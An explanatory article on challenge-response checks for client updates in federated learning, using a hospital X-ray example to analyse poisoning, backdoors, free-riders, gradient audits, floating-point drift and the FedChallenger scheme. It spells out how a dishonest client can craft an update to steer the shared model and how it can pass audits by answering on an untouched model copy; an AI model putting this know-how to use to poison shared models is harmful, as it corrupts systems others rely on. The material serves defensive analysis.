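# Challenge-response checks on client updates in federated learning

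## How client updates are made, and why a server cannot simply trust them

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) with phones in mind, whose photographs and typed messages are good training data but often too private to upload. Later proposals, several of them described in the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), extend it to drug discovery, medical imaging and manufacturing.

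The server cannot see a client's data or observe its training, so it has to rely on the client's own account of what it did. A challenge-response check partly addresses this problem. The server gives the client a task whose correct answer the server knows or can recompute, and treats a wrong answer as evidence of dishonesty.

### One training round

Suppose twenty hospitals want a classifier that tells pneumonia from healthy lungs on chest X-rays. Each has 2,000 labelled images that it is not allowed to share, and a server they all trust runs the training. Only one hospital is dishonest, and the server does not know which.

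Round *t* begins when the server sends every hospital the current parameters, w_t. Hospital *i* copies them and trains the copy on its own images. It takes a small batch of images and computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the model's error on that batch grows fastest. It then moves the parameters a short step the opposite way. With batches of 50, one pass over 2,000 images makes 40 such steps and leaves the hospital with parameters w_i of its own. Its client update is the difference between where it finished and where it started:

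u_i = w_i − w_t

The server adds up the updates, each with a weight a_i, and applies the sum to the shared model:

w_(t+1) = w_t + Σ a_i u_i

The server sends the new parameters to the hospitals and the next round starts. McMahan and colleagues set each weight to the client's share of all training examples, which here is 1/20 for each hospital. That rule relies on clients to report how much data they have. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark suite for attacks on federated learning, uses a simple average over the selected clients, so that a client gains nothing by overstating how much data it has.

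A federation of twenty named institutions is cross-silo. According to Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, such federations usually have no more than a hundred or so organisations, whereas the clients in cross-device federations are typically phones and may number in the millions. A cross-silo server can test the same hospital round after round, keep a record, and expel it under a contract. This is harder in a cross-device federation. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a cross-device server typically picks between 50 and 5,000 devices for a round, will probably meet each device only once in a training task, and has no lasting identifier by which to address it. According to the same survey, an adversary with a single client may be insignificant among phones but could have enormous impact among organisations.

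### What a dishonest client can send

Nothing in the formula requires u_i to come from training. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, and later work has kept the distinction. In data poisoning, the client runs the prescribed training on data or labels that it has deliberately corrupted. The dishonest hospital might relabel its pneumonia cases as healthy. It could also leave every label correct and alter only the images, a "clean-label" attack that *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) describes as harder to detect. In model poisoning, the client sends an update that it has altered or invented.

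Model poisoning gives the client much more freedom. Suppose the dishonest hospital wants to move the shared model by a vector *d*. If the nineteen honest updates add up to *S* and the hospital sends *u*, the server moves the model by (*S* + *u*)/20. The hospital can therefore get the change it wants by sending *u* = 20*d* − *S*. It cannot know *S* exactly, but honest updates tend to be small late in training, so a guess may be good enough. A plain average therefore does not limit how much one client can change the model.

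Either kind of poisoning can have a broad aim, such as making the classifier worse at everything, or a narrow one, such as planting a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model err only on inputs containing a chosen trigger. In the hospital example, the trigger might be a small bright square in the corner of an X-ray that makes the classifier report healthy lungs. Accuracy on ordinary images stays about the same, so testing on them will not reveal the backdoor.

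A free-rider sends a fake update to receive the shared model, or a reward, without doing the training, and has no wish to damage the model. Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, point out that even a client with no data has this incentive wherever participants are rewarded for taking part. The crudest method is to return the parameters unchanged, so that u = 0. If one of twenty hospitals does this, the model moves by 19/20 of the honest average, a slowdown that would be hard to notice in the model itself. A server that looks for zeros will catch it, so Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, also study free-riders that disguise the empty update with random variation.

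Often the server cannot even check an update for zeros. Updates can leak the data behind them. McMahan and colleagues describe a simple text model based on word counts, where the non-zero entries of a gradient show exactly which words the user typed. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the combined update. In a simple version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Every masked update looks like noise, and the masks cancel in the sum. As Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe, this prevents the server from spotting an anomalous update or tracing it to a sender.

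The server can also be compromised. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom, 2026) stresses that such a server can manipulate the aggregation or collude with clients. Checks on clients don't protect against this, and the hospital example assumes an honest server.

### Why an unusual update is poor evidence

If the server can see each update, it can compare them and discard the outliers. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) says that such schemes assume poisoned updates lie geometrically far from honest ones.

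That assumption fails whenever honest clients have different data, which is nearly always the case in federated learning. One hospital treats children, another mostly elderly smokers, and a third has an unusual scanner. Each honest update moves the model towards parameters that suit that hospital's own patients. If only one hospital has X-rays of children, its update is likely to be the outlier, even though the shared model would learn the most from it.

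*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy example in which eleven of 21 clients hold the number −1 and the other ten hold +1. The true mean is −1/21, or about −0.05, but the median is −1. Krum, a rule that selects the one update closest to its nearest neighbours, also outputs −1. Both rules discard the values held by nearly half the clients, even though every client is honest.

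The same thing happened with a classifier of handwritten digits trained across 20 clients, again with no attacker. Each digit had only a fraction as many examples as the one before it. When every client's data came from the same mixture, all the aggregation rules tested reached about 98% accuracy. When the clients' data differed, plain averaging still reached 98.75%, but Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) to 82.6%, and the coordinate-by-coordinate median to 80.4%. The models trained with these three rules had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits.

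Outlier rejection also lets careful attackers through. A client in federated learning receives the current model, so it can shape a false update to have a normal size and spread. Karimireddy and colleagues tested a simpler attack, in which five dishonest clients out of 25 picked one honest client and copied its update every round. No filter can remove the copies, because they are identical to an honest update, but they give one client's data far too much influence. With unequal data, Krum's accuracy dropped to 37.3% under this attack, compared with 92.7% for a plain average with no defence.

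These are small experiments on an easy task, and they do not show that every robust method fails. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), a survey and benchmark, judges distance-based filters inapplicable when clients' data differ, which fits Krum well enough. But centred clipping, which keeps every update and limits how much each can change the result, scored 98.8% in the test without attackers and 91.5% against the copying attack. Clipping cannot identify which hospital is dishonest, however. Mohammed and colleagues argue that any meaningful response to poisoning depends on evidence of who acted, what changed and when, and a statistical oddity in one update is weak evidence of that kind.

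### A question with a known answer

In a challenge-response check, the server seeks better evidence by giving the client a task. The idea comes from authentication, the practice of proving an identity to a computer. Anyone who overhears a password can reuse it. In a challenge-response login, the server instead sends a random number that it has never used before. The user's device combines this number with a secret key and returns the result, which the server checks against what the key should produce. An eavesdropper cannot reuse this result because the next login will use a different number. The scheme therefore needs a fresh challenge, a response that only a compliant party should be able to give, and a comparison of that response with the expected one.

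The same pattern can test whether someone has done some work. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2022) describes SafetyNets, a system for customers who rent computing power. The customer sends the cloud server a random challenge, and the server replies with a short proof that it ran the customer's neural network correctly.

In federated learning, the question is a probe task, and the server compares the client's response with its own reference answer. Honest clients using different makes of computer can round the same calculation differently, so the server usually accepts any response within a set tolerance of its own answer. The secret key carries over least well. A login works because nobody can compute the answer without the key. For a probe task to serve the same purpose, a client that has not followed the training rules must be unable to answer correctly, and whether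 that holds depends on what the task examines.

### Four things a check can examine

The server could check the client's device and stored data. Zhang and Yu describe digital signatures that confirm a client's identity, and schemes in which the client publishes a short fingerprint of its records so that any later change to them can be detected. The server can then verify that the responding machine is the one the hospital enrolled, and that its 2,000 images are the ones it registered.

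A challenge can also be a computation on the server's own data. In *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026), the server draws a fresh batch of 16 examples each round, which clients cannot predict. Each client returns a fingerprint of the gradient that this batch produces on the model it is using. A client that computes the fingerprint on an altered model returns the wrong one. The server can compute the reference answer from what it already has, so it never needs the client's private data.

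In a third kind of check, the replay audit, someone recomputes a training step that the client claims to have done and compares the results. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has clients first publish commitments, which are cryptographic values that fix their data and gradients without revealing them. A random draw then decides which steps a committee will recompute, using encryption-like protection that keeps the images private.

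Finally, the server can examine the submitted update, for instance its length or its distance from the others. Su and colleagues point out that this approach verifies only properties of the update and does not directly establish how the client produced it.

All of these leave the same kind of gap, because a correct response shows only that the client did the work it depends on. The gradient on the server's batch, for example, depends on w_t and the batch but not on u_i, so the dishonest hospital can compute it correctly and attach any update it likes. Kuehne-Schlinkert measured something very close to this, with attackers that altered the model to extract other clients' private data. The check caught them in all 48 cases when they answered on the altered model, but caught none when they kept an untouched copy of w_t and answered on that.

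A replay audit ties the response to the update much more tightly, because the committee recomputes the gradient the client reported. However, Su and colleagues say explicitly that they do not try to determine whether a client's private dataset is benign. The hospital that relabelled its pneumonia cases as healthy before training began would therefore pass every check. Its machine is the enrolled one, its files match the registered fingerprint, it answers the server's batch correctly, and each of its 40 training steps replays to the same result. Only an examination of the update itself might reveal something odd, and the honest children's hospital may well look more suspicious on that test.

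## Setting a task on the server's own data and checking the answer

A probe task is useful only if every honest client arrives at the same answer, or very nearly. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because two honest hospitals can train the same model on the same X-rays and end up with different parameters. The server therefore has to specify the task closely enough that it has one right answer, and then set how much disagreement between honest machines it will accept.

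### What the server has to fix

A model with a single parameter shows how much depends on the details. Suppose the model predicts *y* as *wx*, and its loss on one data point is (*wx* − *y*)²/2, so the gradient with respect to *w* is (*wx* − *y*)*x*. The server tells the client to start at *w* = 0 and use a learning rate of 0.1, which is the factor by which the client multiplies each gradient before subtracting it from *w*. The client must use the data point (1, 2), then (2, 3).

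At (1, 2) the gradient is (0 − 2) × 1 = −2, so *w* rises from 0 to 0.2. At (2, 3) the gradient is (0.4 − 3) × 2 = −5.2, so *w* rises by another 0.52 and ends at 0.72. The server can do the same calculation, which makes 0.72 its reference answer. Other procedures lead elsewhere:

| What the client does | Final *w* |
|---|---|
| Follows the instructions | 0.72 |
| Takes the two points in reverse order | 0.74 |
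| Stops after one step | 0.20 |
| Averages the two gradients and takes a single step | 0.40 |
| Adds momentum, so that each step also repeats 90% of the previous one | 0.90 |

Reversing the order moves the answer by only 0.02. A server with a tolerance of 0.05 would accept that, but it would still reject the client that stopped early. The answer alone does not reveal why a client went wrong, however. A hospital whose software shuffles its data by default could return 0.74 in all innocence, so the server has to rule out such explanations in advance. For a real network, it has to fix at least the following:

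- The starting model. Every gradient depends on the current parameters, so the client must begin with exactly the values that the server used.
- The data, including any preprocessing. Two ways of shrinking an X-ray to the network's input size produce slightly different pixels.
- The order of the examples and their grouping into batches.
- The random seed, a number from which software generates its random choices. Many networks use dropout, for instance, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step.
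- The optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, along with its learning rate and any momentum left over from earlier steps.
- The number of steps.
- The software and its version, since a new release may carry out the same operation in a different way.

A shared seed does not guarantee identical results. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for one of the main neural network libraries, warns that results may differ between releases and between types of processor even when the seeds are identical. One program can also draw random numbers from PyTorch, Python and the numerical library NumPy, each of which has its own seed. PyTorch also has a feature that times several algorithms for the same operation and keeps the fastest. Because the timings fluctuate, it can choose different algorithms on two runs on the same machine. A client can turn this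 feature off and force the library to use deterministic algorithms, though this usually makes the computation slower.

Even then, two kinds of chip may turn one seed into different random numbers. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe training a language model so that outsiders could recompute any training step exactly. They found that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from the same seed. They therefore calculate the random number at position *i* directly from the seed and *i*, so the result doesn't depend on which chip does the work or how the chip divides it up. Because conventional software changes the batch order when the number of machines changes, they also define one fixed sequence of training text before dividing it among the machines.

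### Why honest machines still disagree

Even if the server has fixed all of this, honest clients can still return different numbers, because computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after every operation.

On a computer that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. Real hardware commonly keeps about seven digits, but computing a gradient involves many long sums, and a GPU splits each sum among thousands of parallel threads. Different GPUs split the sums differently, so they round at different points.

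Besides the order of addition, the number of rounding steps can change the result. Donaghy and colleagues give the example of a × b + c, which some instructions round only at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. Chips also differ in how they handle numbers extremely close to zero. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, whereas NVIDIA's keep them by default.

These differences are small in a single operation, but they can grow during training because each step builds on the result of the last. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained a model on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, the same seed and deterministic settings, and the results still diverged. According to the paper, models trained on different GPUs can reach similar overall accuracy but make very different predictions.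 A long probe task would examine more of the training procedure, but it would also give honest clients' results more time to diverge.

### The gradient audit, step by step

Kuehne-Schlinkert's gradient audit, from a preprint of October 2026, keeps the task about as short as it can be. The client computes one gradient on one batch and takes no training step, so the server does not have to fix an optimiser or a number of steps. Each round runs as follows:

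1. The server uses a secret seed to draw its unpredictable batch of 16 examples and sends the batch to every client.
2. Each client computes the gradient that this batch produces on the model it is using.
3. The client quantises the gradient, which means that it rounds every number to a coarse grid. Most of the tiny differences between machines disappear at this point.
4. The client divides the rounded gradient into blocks of 256 numbers and hashes them. A hash is a short code that changes completely if any number in the block changes. To save time and bandwidth, the client can hash and return only 256 blocks, which the challenge determines.
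5. The server computes the same hashes from its own copy of the model and finds the share of blocks that disagree. This share is the client's mismatch. If it exceeds the tolerance of 0.05, the client fails.

In the hospital example, the server would need 16 X-rays of its own. Their labels would not have to be correct, since the client and the server would get the same gradient from the same labels even if the labels were wrong. The audit tests only whether the client evaluated the model it received, which does not depend on how well that model diagnoses pneumonia.

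Kuehne-Schlinkert built the audit to catch clients that alter the model to extract private data, and it does not examine the client update. Kuehne-Schlinkert describes an attacker that adds to its update a disturbance one tenth the update's size, in a direction chosen to escape similarity filters. The disturbance does not change the gradient on the server's batch, so the attacker passes the audit.

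Answering correctly also takes much less computation than honest training. Each of the twenty hospitals trains on 2,000 images per round, and the probe contains 16, or 0.8% as many. A free-rider could answer the probe and skip the training.

### Setting the tolerance

In the simplest design, each client would send one hash of its entire gradient, and the server would compare it with the hash of its own. Exact hashes are unusable across different hardware because the whole hash changes if an honest client's gradient differs in the last digit of one number among millions. A mismatch also shows only that the two gradients differ somewhere.

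Rounding beforehand helps, but some numbers lie almost exactly on the boundary between two rounded values. Srivastava and colleagues illustrate this with the sum of 10.02, about 13.163 and 0.2. Adding the numbers in two different orders gives 32-bit results that differ only in their last digits, but these results fall on opposite sides of a boundary, so the computer rounds them to different 16-bit numbers.

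Hashing each block separately means that one changed number affects only its own block's hash. Kuehne-Schlinkert measured the remaining mismatches by comparing different numbers of CPU threads, a GPU and separate physical machines. When all calculations ran on CPUs, the hashes from the worst pair of honest machines differed on 3.21% of the blocks. If the changes are scattered at random, this corresponds to roughly one changed number in 7,800.

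GPUs did far worse, with honest answers from a GPU and a CPU differing on as many as 86.8% of the blocks. The smallest mismatch from an actual attack was 65%, so an honest hospital could look more suspicious than an attacker, and no tolerance could separate the two. The audit therefore requires every client to compute its answer on a CPU, even if it trains on a GPU. This makes the answers comparable, but the tested calculation then runs on a different processor from the training it is meant to verify.

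Kuehne-Schlinkert does not explain why the gap between GPU and CPU is so large, but reduced precision may be part of the reason. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), modern NVIDIA GPUs typically carry out supposedly 32-bit matrix multiplications in TF32, a format that keeps only ten binary digits (about three decimal digits) of each input's significand. Software may use TF32 without notifying the user. If TF32 is the cause here, switching it off might shrink the gap considerably, though it would not remove differences in the order of addition.

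The other way to deal with drift is to eliminate it. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a library that performs each operation in the same order on every supported chip. Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps to train their 1.6-billion-parameter model, so anyone can repeat a training step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary CPU and get exactly the same bits. Training took about five times as long as with optimised PyTorch.

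That is a large slowdown for a whole training run, but a probe task is tiny. The reference gradient in Kuehne-Schlinkert's larger experiment took 25 milliseconds, so even a tenfold slowdown would add only about a quarter of a second per round. Exact comparison might therefore suit probe tasks better than training. All the hospitals would have to install the same library, and it would have to support every operation in their network.

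Some newer work may make exact answers faster to compute or remove the need for CPUs. *CertiSum* (2026) reports bit-for-bit identical training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, often faster than training in a standard 16-bit format, but only for one low-precision number format. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a given GPU's matrix arithmetic exactly on a CPU. If this works for the operations in a probe task, a server could check a hospital's GPU answer without owning the same GPU.

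A federation that keeps a tolerance could set it by calculating the largest rounding error that the arithmetic allows, or by measuring the errors that honest machines make. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches for customers who rent computing power and want to check that a provider ran the right neural network. In tests of four models on four types of GPU, the measured limits for language models and similar networks were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones.

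Yao and colleagues attacked their own system with small errors designed to stay within its limits. Up to 2.4% of attacks on one language model succeeded against the theoretical limits, but none succeeded against the measured limits, even after the researchers loosened them threefold. The system rejected no honest results.

The hospitals could follow this example by running the probe on each type of machine before training begins and setting the tolerance somewhat above the largest mismatch. Su and colleagues calibrate the boundary for replayed private training steps in much the same way. Ideally the server would do these runs on machines it controls, because a dishonest hospital reporting its own results could exaggerate its drift and loosen the test for everyone.

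### What the audit caught

Kuehne-Schlinkert's main experiment used CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten categories. Five simulated clients shared 1,500 images and trained a network of 2.2 million parameters for twelve rounds. One or two of the five were attackers.

The attackers used two methods, both of which alter the client's copy of the model. In the first, a generative attack, the client searches for inputs that the model assigns to a chosen category with high confidence, to reconstruct what other participants' data look like. The second takes five steps that increase the model's error on selected examples. The model's reaction helps reveal whether those examples were in someone's training data.

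The audit caught 48 attackers when they answered on the altered model, in runs with eight random seeds for each set-up. The smallest mismatch among these attackers was 0.65. None of the 320 honest clients had a mismatch above zero, so the hashes raised no false alarms.

The figure for honest clients is less impressive than it looks, because the simulator ran them all on the same hardware, so they did not show the drift that the tolerance is meant to absorb. The separate measurement of 0.0321 is a better guide to what to expect in a real federation. The 48 catches are also not much like 48 independent trials because, as Kuehne-Schlinkert points out, the hashes depend only on the state of the model and repeat exactly. The size of the gap between honest and dishonest mismatches is therefore more informative than the number of catches.

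The audit again caught all 48 attackers in a factory quality-control federation with five sites and thirty rounds, and the smallest mismatch was 0.90. The network had 26.3 million parameters for only 1,950 records, which would be a strange choice for a useful classifier, but the experiment is still a valid test of whether clients evaluated the right model. A network about a hundredth of that size gave the same detection results. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because the data belong to the project's partners.

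Kuehne-Schlinkert also tried 42 combinations of rounding grid and block size, from 64 to 4,096 numbers per block, and a tolerance of 0.05 separated attackers from honest clients in every one. However, this is weak evidence about mixed hardware. A larger block is more likely to contain a number that drifted on an honest client, which can change the block's hash. If the changed numbers are scattered at random, drift that changes the hashes of 3.2% of 256-number blocks would change the hashes of about 41% of 4,096-number blocks. A federation with varied machines should probably keep its blocks small.

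Kuehne-Schlinkert tested detection with 5, 20 and 50 clients, of which 10%, 20% or 40% were malicious. The server used the hashes to identify every attacker, with no false alarms. It compares each client's answer with the server's own reference answer, so the other clients' answers don't affect the result.

Unlike outlier rejection, checking against a reference answer does not require an honest majority among the clients, which is an important advantage. If the server had no reference answer and accepted whatever most hospitals returned, eleven colluding hospitals out of twenty could agree on a false answer and make the nine honest ones appear to be cheating. With a reference answer, even nineteen colluding hospitals could not make the twentieth fail or get a wrong answer of their own accepted. The method does need an honest server that holds the correct model and computes the answer correctly.

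The check takes the server little time. For the network of 26.3 million parameters, the server took 25 milliseconds to compute the reference gradient and 6.8 milliseconds to hash 256 of the 102,601 blocks. The total was about 32 milliseconds, or 3.8% of an ordinary 854-millisecond round. Hashing every block would have taken 206 milliseconds instead of 6.8. Hashing fewer blocks also cut each client's response from 1.74 MB to 4.35 kB. The server computes its answer once per round however many clients take part, and comparing fifty responses with it took less than a millisecond.

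### Why timing failed

Some attackers never alter the model. A client can save each version the server sends and analyse it for traces of other people's data, and it will still answer the probe correctly. The audit also times the client, because the extra analysis might slow it down.

Kuehne-Schlinkert judged the delays in two ways. Comparing each client with its own past speed caught none of these passive attackers, because they did the extra work in every round and so their past speed already reflected it. Comparing clients with one another caught them all when network delays were steady, but flagged honest clients when delays varied widely. In simulations, the false alarm rate was zero with variations of up to 100 milliseconds, but reached 50% at 200 milliseconds and 78% at 400.

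Real networks between institutions may be steadier than that. Delays on a link from Europe to North America and another from Europe to Australia typically varied by only about 2.5 milliseconds. But timing proved unreliable even without a network. When Kuehne-Schlinkert repeated identical runs six times on one idle computer, the hashes were the same every time, but the number of false alarms varied. With five clients, it ranged from 0 to 4 among 16 honest clients, and with twenty clients, from 6 to 18 among 64.

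A server should therefore not expel a hospital for answering slowly. Comparing response times between clients also lets a large enough group of colluding clients change what counts as a normal delay, a weakness that checking against a reference answer avoids.

### Whether 256 blocks are enough

Checking 256 blocks out of 102,601 saves most of the cost, but it turns an exact measurement into an estimate. Kuehne-Schlinkert justifies the sample with a formula. If an attacker changes a fraction *f* of all blocks, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

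(1 − f)^256

With 89% of the blocks changed, this is about 4 × 10^−246. The paper gives 3 × 10^−253, but the error has no practical effect.

The formula does not give the chance that an attacker passes, however, because a client can pass with some wrong blocks. A tolerance of 0.05 corresponds to 12.8 blocks out of 256, so the server accepts up to twelve errors. If the sample is random, the chance of passing is the chance that it contains at most twelve changed blocks:

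P(pass) = Σ C(256, k) f^k (1 − f)^(256−k), summed over k = 0 to 12

Here C(256, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* blocks from 256. Both formulas give nearly zero for an attack that changes almost every block, but they differ greatly for a small alteration. If a client changes 6% of the blocks, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about one in eight million, while the chance that the client passes the round is about 23%.

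The same calculation shows that honest clients can fail the check by chance, which Kuehne-Schlinkert does not discuss. If a hospital's CPU differs from the server's as much as the CPUs in the worst measured pair differ from each other, the true mismatch is 0.0321. A sample of 256 blocks will then contain about eight mismatched blocks on average, which is within the limit. But in about 7% of rounds it will contain thirteen or more, and the honest hospital will fail.

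The audit uses a client's highest mismatch over all rounds, so the chance of failing grows with each round. If the hospital had the worst measured drift in every round, it would have about a 59% chance of failing at least once in twelve rounds. A hospital with a true mismatch of 0.01 would fail only a few times in a million rounds. The CIFAR-10 experiment could not have exposed this problem because its clients ran on one computer and had no drift.

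The simplest fix is to raise the tolerance. At 0.10, a client fails only if 26 or more blocks are wrong, so the honest hospital with a mismatch of 0.0321 would fail about three times in ten million rounds. An attacker with a mismatch of 0.65 would typically have about 166 wrong blocks in a sample, so the change would not help any of the 48 attackers in either experiment.

A higher tolerance does let smaller alterations through. Kuehne-Schlinkert acknowledges that an attacker who changed only a few parts of the network could stay below the limit, and raising the limit gives such an attacker more room. Taking a larger sample avoids this trade-off, as the same binomial calculation shows for three settings. The figures are the chances in a single round and do not come from the paper:

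| Blocks sampled | Tolerance | Honest client with mismatch 0.0321 fails | Client that changes 6% of blocks passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.05 | 7% | 23% |
| 256 | 0.10 | 0.00003% | 99% |
| 4,096 | 0.05 | less than 0.00001% | 0.3% |

A sample of 4,096 blocks would increase the response to about 70 kB, which is negligible for a hospital. The server's hashing would take more than 6.8 milliseconds but less than the 206 needed to hash every block. However, the larger sample would only make the estimate of each client's mismatch more precise. If a hospital buys a new machine whose true mismatch with the server is 0.06, the hospital will still fail in almost every round, and the server will have to raise the tolerance or change how the hospital computes its answer.

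## Asking about the client's device and stored data

The gradient audit works because the server can compute the reference answer itself. The server cannot compute answers to questions about a hospital's computer or X-rays, which it has never seen. Two published schemes instead collect answers from the client at the start and later check that they have not changed. Because the client supplies the reference answers, a pass shows only that its answers are consistent.

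### How FedChallenger questions a client

Moyeen, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *FedChallenger*, describe a defence with two layers. The first questions clients, with the aim of keeping attackers out of training altogether, and the second filters the updates of the clients that remain. The questioning works as follows:

1. A client that wants to take part agrees on a secret key with the server. They use the Diffie–Hellman exchange, a standard way for two computers to arrive at a shared secret over a connection that others can read.
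2. The server asks a set of enrolment questions and stores the answers. The examples in the paper are CPU speed, memory capacity, fan speed, the size of the data folder, and the hashes of data points at randomly chosen positions.
3. Once training begins, the server picks random questions from this set, encrypts them with the shared key and sends them to the client.
4. The server measures how similar each response is to the stored answer. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the answer counts as right.
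5. A right answer multiplies the client's trust score by a fixed factor, and a wrong answer divides it by the same factor.
6. After the last question, the server excludes the client unless its score is above a second threshold.

In the first round, the server removes a client as soon as one answer fails to match, according to the paper's text, but in the pseudocode a wrong answer only lowers the trust score.

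The stricter version would fail some honest hospitals, because several of these quantities change in normal use. Fan speed varies from minute to minute, and the data folder grows whenever a hospital adds an X-ray. A similarity threshold can allow for a slightly larger folder, but not a changed hash. Moyeen and colleagues do not say how they measure similarity or what thresholds they used.

Clients question the server in the same way and can leave if its answers change. This might expose an impostor, but not a compromised server that manipulates the aggregation, because that server still has the same processor and fan.

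### How the trust score adds up

Suppose a client starts with a trust score of 1, each wrong answer divides the score by a factor of 2, and the threshold for exclusion is 0.2. After three wrong answers, the score has fallen to 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.125, so the server excludes the client.

The pseudocode takes the client's existing score as an input and sets no upper limit, so if the server carries scores over from round to round, a client could build up trust before it starts to misbehave. A client that first gives ten right answers would have a score of 1,024. Twelve wrong answers would only bring it down to 0.25, so the server would need thirteen to exclude it.

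Mixing different kinds of question in one score causes a further problem. Suppose a client alters all its images after enrolment but keeps the folder the same size. Of the five kinds of question in the paper's examples, it now gets only the hashes wrong. If each kind comes up equally often, four answers in five are right and the client's trust tends to rise. To be excluded, it must at some point have given three more wrong answers than right ones. The chance that this ever happens, however long the server keeps asking, is

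(0.2 / 0.8)³ = 1/64

or about 1.6%. Capping the score at 1 would help, because the server would then exclude the client sooner or later, but it would take 135 questions on average. It would be simpler to keep the data hashes out of the shared score and investigate whenever one of them changes.

### Why the robustness bound does not hold

Moyeen and colleagues offer a theorem to show that the questions protect against poisoning. They claim that after *d* questions, the probability that a malicious client still has enough trust is at most

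(1/α)^(d − log_α(T₀/T_min))

Here α is the trust factor, T₀ is the starting score and T_min is the threshold. With the values above and ten questions, the bound is about 0.5%.

The bound wrongly uses 1/α as a limit on the client's chance of answering correctly. The server chooses α to set how much trust a client gains or loses with each answer. If the server raised α from 2 to 10, the bound would fall from 0.5% to about one in two billion, even though the questions would be no harder.

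The formula fails even for a client that has to guess. Suppose the client gets each answer right half the time, as 1/α would imply for α = 2. It needs at least four right answers out of ten to finish above the threshold, and it has an 83% chance of getting them.

An actual poisoner may not have to guess. If the dishonest hospital sends an invented update from its enrolled computer and doesn't change its files, it can answer all ten questions truthfully, so it is certain to pass and finishes with a score of 1,024.

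The paper's other security calculations concern outsiders. One gives the chance of guessing a response at random, and another puts the chance of finding a 128-bit key by brute force at about 2^−128. These are reasonable arguments that a stranger would struggle to impersonate a hospital, but they don't cover the dishonest hospital, which already has the key and knows its own computer.

### The filter and the accuracy results

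The second layer uses cosine similarity to compare the parameters that each pair of clients returned. This measure is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each client, the server calculates how far that client's similarities typically lie from the median of all similarities. If the gap is large, the server marks the client as unusual.

The server then sets a limit equal to the median gap plus the variance of the gaps. If any client's gap exceeds the limit, the server averages only the clients with the smallest gaps. Otherwise, it keeps all the clients, after an adjustment that Moyeen and colleagues call consensus boosting. As printed, and with a positive weight, the formula for this adjustment moves each client's parameters further from the median, which is the opposite of what the name suggests. Finally, the server discards the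 averaged result if the model's loss is too high.

According to the paper, the filter removes no clients when there is no attack, but the formula does not guarantee this. Suppose the gaps of twenty honest hospitals are spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.15. The variance is about 0.0009, so the limit is 0.101, and the largest gap, 0.15, is well above it. The server would keep nineteen hospitals and drop the most unusual one, which could easily be the hospital that treats children.

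Moyeen and colleagues tested the whole system with 100 simulated clients, each holding images from only two categories. The clients trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, on four public datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), EMNIST (digits and letters), FMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). In the model-poisoning test, 40% of the clients replaced their parameters with random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

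The table compares FedChallenger's accuracy in that test with that of three alternatives. The trimmed mean discards extreme values before averaging, and Stake has clients vote on updates through a blockchain.

| Dataset | Relative to a plain average | Relative to the trimmed mean | Relative to Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.9 times as high | 2.65 points higher | 0.5% higher |
| EMNIST | 3.2 times as high | 11.15 points higher | 2.4% lower |
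| FMNIST | 3.68 times as high | 14.24 points higher | 9.5% lower |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.7 times as high | 24.85 points higher | 1.1% higher |

The paper's abstract reports 3–10% higher accuracy under attack than the closest competitor. This does not match the last column, where Stake is ahead on two datasets and slightly behind on the others.

The data-poisoning test used label flipping, in which compromised clients replace correct labels with random wrong ones. With 40% of clients compromised, FedChallenger's lead on CIFAR-10 was about 10% over Stake, 12% over a method that clusters updates, and 15% over Shap, which checks for signs of poisoning in the features that drive a model's predictions. On MNIST, its lead over Shap was negligible. Shap also did better on EMNIST with 30% of clients compromised, based on the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false positives.

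These are respectable results for the system as a whole, but they don't show whether the questions contributed anything. In what the paper calls an ablation study, Moyeen and colleagues varied the share of compromised clients, the batch size and the learning rate, whereas an ablation study normally removes one component at a time to see what it adds. They report no run with the filter alone or with the questions alone. They also don't report how many attackers the questions excluded, how many honest clients failed, or how the simulated attackers answered.

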